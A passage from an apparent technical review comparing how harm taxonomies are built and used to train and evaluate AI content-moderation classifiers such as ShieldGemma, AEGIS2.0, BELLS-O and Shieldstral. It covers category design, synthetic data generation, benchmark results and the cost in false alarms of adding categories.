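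The original *ShieldGemma* paper (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method and doesn't mention Simula. The team started from AART, the list-based method for writing red-teaming prompts. A language model listed topics and subtopics for four kinds of harm: hate speech, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment. It also listed uses such as emails and tweets. From these lists the team generated 50,000 user prompts and 50,000 pairs of prompts and responses. A further 20,000 examples came from a loop in which one model suggested how to make the data more varied or difficult and another followed the suggestions. The team then added 14,000 examples from an existing set of conversations.

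An algorithm reduced the pool to 15,000 examples, favouring those for which an earlier model's predictions were uncertain while keeping a spread of subjects. Three people labelled each example, and the majority vote decided its label. Human labelling is an important safeguard because a prompt that a model wrote for the "hate speech" node might be harmless. The team used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing.

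ShieldGemma's written policy covers the four harms above plus violence and obscenity. The test data contained only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity, and the team reported separate results only for the four harms it had generated data for. The published evidence therefore shows coverage of at most four of the policy's six harms.

### Simula's training experiments

The nearest measurements of what a taxonomy adds to training come from the Simula paper, though none of the tasks is harm detection. Davidson and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write training data for a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, matching software vulnerabilities to types of weakness, law exams, school mathematics, and general exam questions in three languages. For each task they generated up to 512,000 items and compared five versions of the system:

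| Version | Levels of the tree sampled | Varied prompts | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Top only | No | No |
| Local | Top only | Yes | No |
| Global | All | No | No |
| Local and global | All | Yes | No |
| Full system | All | Yes | Yes |

"Varied prompts" means that the model first turned each set of nodes into scenarios and made half of them more complex.

Sampling from the whole tree did not reliably help by itself. It failed to beat the baseline on law, and on mathematics it improved slightly more slowly as the data grew. Varying the prompts alone was also unreliable. On the multiple-choice security questions, its benefit levelled off earlier than the benefit of versions that used the whole tree. Combining the two methods improved results on every task and at every dataset size.

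This may be because a deep node narrows a model's subject without varying how the model writes about it. A hundred items on "lottery scams" could still all be emails about a prize from a foreign bank.

The vulnerability task is the most like moderation, because the model reads a description and names a category. On this task, varied prompts without the deeper levels did much worse with 4,000 or 16,000 examples. A harm classifier with many nodes and few examples might also depend on the deeper levels, but this is a guess from one task in another field.

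The critic's effect also depended on the subject. It rejected 3% of the general exam items and significantly improved the results. It rejected 61% of the law items, probably because Gemini answered only 57% of the real questions correctly. More complex items added ten percentage points in mathematics but did not help in law. If a model judges some kind of abuse poorly, difficult synthetic examples of that abuse could teach a classifier the wrong labels.

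The baseline also used the top level of a taxonomy, so the experiments compare a shallow tree with a deep one. They don't test training without a tree or with an expert tree. To isolate the taxonomy's effect on harm detection, researchers could train the same classifier on equal amounts of data from an expert tree, a synthetic tree and no tree, with the same prompts and human labels throughout.

### How AEGIS2.0 and BELLS-O chose their categories

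*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of extra categories on a harm classifier, although people supplied the categories. The NVIDIA team built a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations. They took 12 core categories from the overlap between existing lists, including those of OpenAI, Meta and MLCommons. If a harmful item fitted none of these, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine more categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation and copyright.

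This method finds gaps in the taxonomy by applying it to collected prompts, so each new category starts with real examples. It can't find harms that don't appear in those prompts. Annotators could also mark ambiguous items "Needs Caution", which leaves each operator to decide whether to block them.

The team then trained a classifier with and without the nine extra categories in its instructions. The F1 scores for telling harmful from harmless were:

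| Test set | Core categories only | With the nine extra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| WildGuard prompts | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| WildGuard responses | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| XSTest responses | 0.789 | 0.847 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.803 |

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues conclude that a more detailed taxonomy improves detection, noting that the WildGuard data contains many harms, such as phishing and malware, that the core list lacked. But nearly all of the average gain comes from XSTest. On the other three sets, the average rises by less than 0.002, because the loss on OpenAI's data cancels most of the gain on WildGuard. OpenAI's data uses the company's own short list of categories, so the nine extra categories had little to add there and may have led the classifier to flag text that OpenAI's policy allows. The published scores don't separate false alarms from misses, so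 this explanation is untested.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) uses 11 harm categories to test moderation systems rather than train them. It compares 33 systems, both specialised classifiers and general models such as GPT-5.4. Three of the categories (weapons of mass destruction, cyber offences and harmful manipulation) come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The other eight come from a review of existing taxonomies.

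They rejected taxonomies with more than 50 categories as too granular and some shorter ones as incomplete. Others were lopsided, with several categories for cyberattacks but only one covering assault, drug offences and harassment. In a balanced test, cyberattacks would then dominate the average.

Using only 11 categories also makes each category's result more precise. The input test has 100 harmful prompts per category, and two of the researchers approved every one. If a system catches 95% of the prompts in a category, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Spreading the same 1,100 prompts over 50 categories would leave 22 in each and raise the margin to about nine points. Keeping 100 in each would mean reviewing 5,000 prompts.

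The drawback is less detail, since a system could miss one kind of privacy violation and still do well on "Privacy". Waibl and colleagues also excluded borderline content, leaving material on which reasonable people agree. The best systems caught 93% to 96% of the harmful material, but this is little evidence of how they would perform on the cases where moderators struggle.

### Why training and testing need different trees

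Using one taxonomy for both training and testing hides the taxonomy's gaps, as it does in red-teaming. A classifier trained without examples of sextortion could score 95% on a test that also has none. The classifier could also learn the way the taxonomy divides harms, then fail when a customer's policy divides them differently.

ShieldGemma's own test has this weakness because its training and test examples came from the same pipeline. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity gave their models an advantage over GPT-4, which was not trained on such examples. Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.828 on their own prompts. On outside data, it scored 0.821 on OpenAI's moderation set but 0.694 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts.

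Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model from July 2026, answers yes-or-no questions about a text or image, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Most of its 54.1 million training samples come from public datasets. To teach it finer distinctions, Calvi and colleagues added 4.4 million samples based on a taxonomy of 73 categories in 11 groups. They derived this taxonomy from those of 11 existing datasets.

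For each of these samples, a language model rewrites a harmless text to fit one category but not a neighbouring one. For example, the new text might encourage arson without involving kidnapping. The model also writes a question about each category, and the classifier learns to answer yes to the question about violence and no to the one about kidnapping. The text also counts as a yes for every category above its leaf category in the taxonomy.

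The team designed the test tree by hand, from scratch, according to four principles:

- sibling categories must not overlap, so that each text belongs to exactly one leaf
- categories differ by type of harm, not by severity
- names describe concrete actions rather than abstract legal concepts
- every category has at least one sibling, so that a test can contrast the two

The resulting tree has 12 groups, 26 subcategories and 52 leaves. It differs a good deal from the training tree:

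| Subject | Training tree | Test tree |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 15 leaves | 4 leaves |
| Crime | One group with 13 leaves | Three groups with 12 leaves |
| Sexual content | 3 leaves, divided by explicitness | 4 leaves, divided by consent |
| Privacy | 2 leaves | 4 leaves |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards | 3 leaves | None |

No leaf in one tree exactly matches a leaf in the other. The final test also used different language models to write and check the texts, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising a familiar style.

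The no-overlap principle is difficult to follow in practice. "Doxxing" and "PII Disclosure" (the release of personally identifiable information) are siblings in the test tree, but doxing usually releases such information. "Violent Threats" is under "Mass Violence", although many threats are against one person. That may be why Shieldstral scores 90.8% and 91.9% on the two leaves under "Mass Violence" but 72.6% on the parent.

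### What Shieldstral's generated data changed

On the final test, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model almost seven times its size that writes out its reasoning first, scored 94.1%. To see what the generated data contributed, Calvi and colleagues used a separate validation set, built on the test tree but written by the same language models as the training data:

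| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Neighbouring harms wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | About 10% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | About 51% |
| Final merged settings | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | About 13% |

The last column is a calculation from the published figures. Before safety training, the model always answered no and was right 37.8% of the time, so 37.8% of the items must have "no" as the correct answer. The share that each version wrongly flags is then:

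1 − (accuracy − 0.622 × recall) / 0.378

The generated data more than doubled the classifier's recall, but it also led the classifier to label about half of the negative items as positive. Labeling every item positive would give an F1 of 76.7% on this set, so part of the rise in F1 came from labeling more items positive. The classifier did improve, though, since its accuracy rose from 62.7% to 77.6%, and labeling every item positive would give only 62.2%.

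The team recovered most of the precision by merging the parameters of three models, with a 60% weight on the version trained on all the data, 30% on the public-data version and 10% on a general-purpose model.

The wrongly flagged items in this test were harmful texts of another kind, so the 51% doesn't measure how often the classifier would block harmless posts. On the AEGIS2.0 validation data, which contains ordinary safe material, the generated data lowered F1 only from 88.5% to 87.1% and precision by less than one point. Merging raised F1 to 88.0%.

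The two trees are less independent at the top level. Ten of the 12 test groups have a loose counterpart among the training groups, and the training tree covers the other two under criminal activity. The results therefore show that the classifier can handle new divisions of familiar harms, but not how it would do on a kind of harm that neither tree contains, such as the disclosures by abused children that existing safety taxonomies leave out. The study also isn't evidence for synthetic taxonomies, because one tree came from existing datasets and people designed the other.

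### The cost of extra categories

Davidson and colleagues accept excess categories in their trees. This is mostly harmless when a tree supplies test prompts, because an excess category wastes only a few prompts, but in a classifier it adds a rule about what people may say.

Suppose a model adds "disrespect for religion" to a tree of online harms. A judge model could well accept it as relevant and well placed. But the 2020 typology deliberately excludes criticism of a religion from Identity Attack, so a classifier trained on the new node would learn to flag speech that the experts chose to permit. If the node were near the top of the tree, cutting off the lower levels wouldn't remove it, so someone would have to notice it and take it out.

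False alarms also add up. Many systems flag a text if any one category applies. If each category wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts, and these errors are independent, the share of harmless posts flagged is:

17 categories: 1 − 0.999^17 = 1.7%

50 categories: 1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

On a platform with a million harmless posts a day, the longer list would block about 32,000 more of them. Real errors overlap across categories, so the increase would be smaller, but adding a category can't reduce the number of flags unless the team also raises the threshold. Zeng and colleagues combine ShieldGemma's categories similarly, by taking the highest probability among them, and warn that the model may be too conservative.

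A category can also be too broad to learn. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification*, the developers widened the MLCommons category for specialised advice to cover any advice that leads to harm. Every classifier they tested, from 4 million to 8 billion parameters, caught only about 14% of the material. Since size made no difference, they attribute the failure to the category. Advice on how to commit fraud has the form of ordinary advice but the content of fraud, so they propose to file it under fraud. The classifiers usually labelled the harmful text they missed as safe rather than as another harm, so the unclear category boundary let harmful text through.

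Developers disagree about how fine the categories should be. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025) argues that nine subcategories of hate speech are pointless for a medical chatbot that should block all of them, and cites six earlier studies in which more classes made classifiers less accurate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that synthetic training data should be generated from narrow subcategories, because a generator given a broad instruction keeps writing the same few typical cases and misses the rest.

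The taxonomy used to generate a classifier's training data doesn't have to supply its labels. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses 55 narrow classes to collect images but trains its classifier to predict only 15 broader ones. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) has 16 categories and generates its training data at a finer level. This arrangement suits a large taxonomy written by a language model, because people need to define and defend only the broad categories. A bad narrow category would still put bad examples into the training set. Neither study measures how much the arrangement improves accuracy.

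A tree of harms also omits the harmless content that a classifier must learn not to flag. HaloGuard's developers therefore write two kinds of harmless examples. Some resemble a particular harm in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, and others come from 17 everyday subjects such as education, health and programming. The first kind marks the boundary of a category, much as the experts' exceptions do in the 2020 typology.

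Measured false alarms need checking too. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviews its classifier's apparent mistakes and finds that the benchmark's "safe" label was debatable in a notable portion of the false alarms. The same doubt applies to the guard models' results on the NodeSyn prompts.

### Classifiers that read a policy at run time

Newer classifiers make an unwanted category easier to remove. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer supplies a written policy along with each text, and the model decides whether the text violates it. The developer can revise the policy without retraining the model. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* is a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which each request can turn categories on or off and set the detector's sensitivity. A creative-writing site could turn off the political category, while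 a bank could concentrate on data leaks and fraudulent advice.

These systems weaken the objection to large trees, because an operator can start with many categories and activate only a few. They also make the text under each node more important. A synthetic tree supplies the name "harassment", but the classifier also needs a definition that specifies whether a rude restaurant review counts.

Safety classifiers don't automatically cover new categories either. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues tested their classifier on four categories absent from its training policy. Its F1 scores were 0.895 for medical advice, 0.875 for legal advice, 0.722 for financial advice and 0.699 for requests to generate explicit images. Adding dialogues in which a chatbot must keep to permitted topics to the training data raised all four scores, with the largest gain on explicit images, to 0.772. Training on general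 rule-following seems to have helped the classifier apply rules it had not seen, though the test prompts were synthetic.

Real policies contain more detail than a category name. *SafePyramid* (2026) pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies containing 61,699 rules, or about 20 per policy, and tests whether classifiers can apply these policies, including ones that are new to them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) runs a similar test on images, and part of it uses policy definitions held out from training. Developers of classifiers that must apply new policies can no longer list every category in advance, so they have to measure coverage again whenever an operator writes a new policy.
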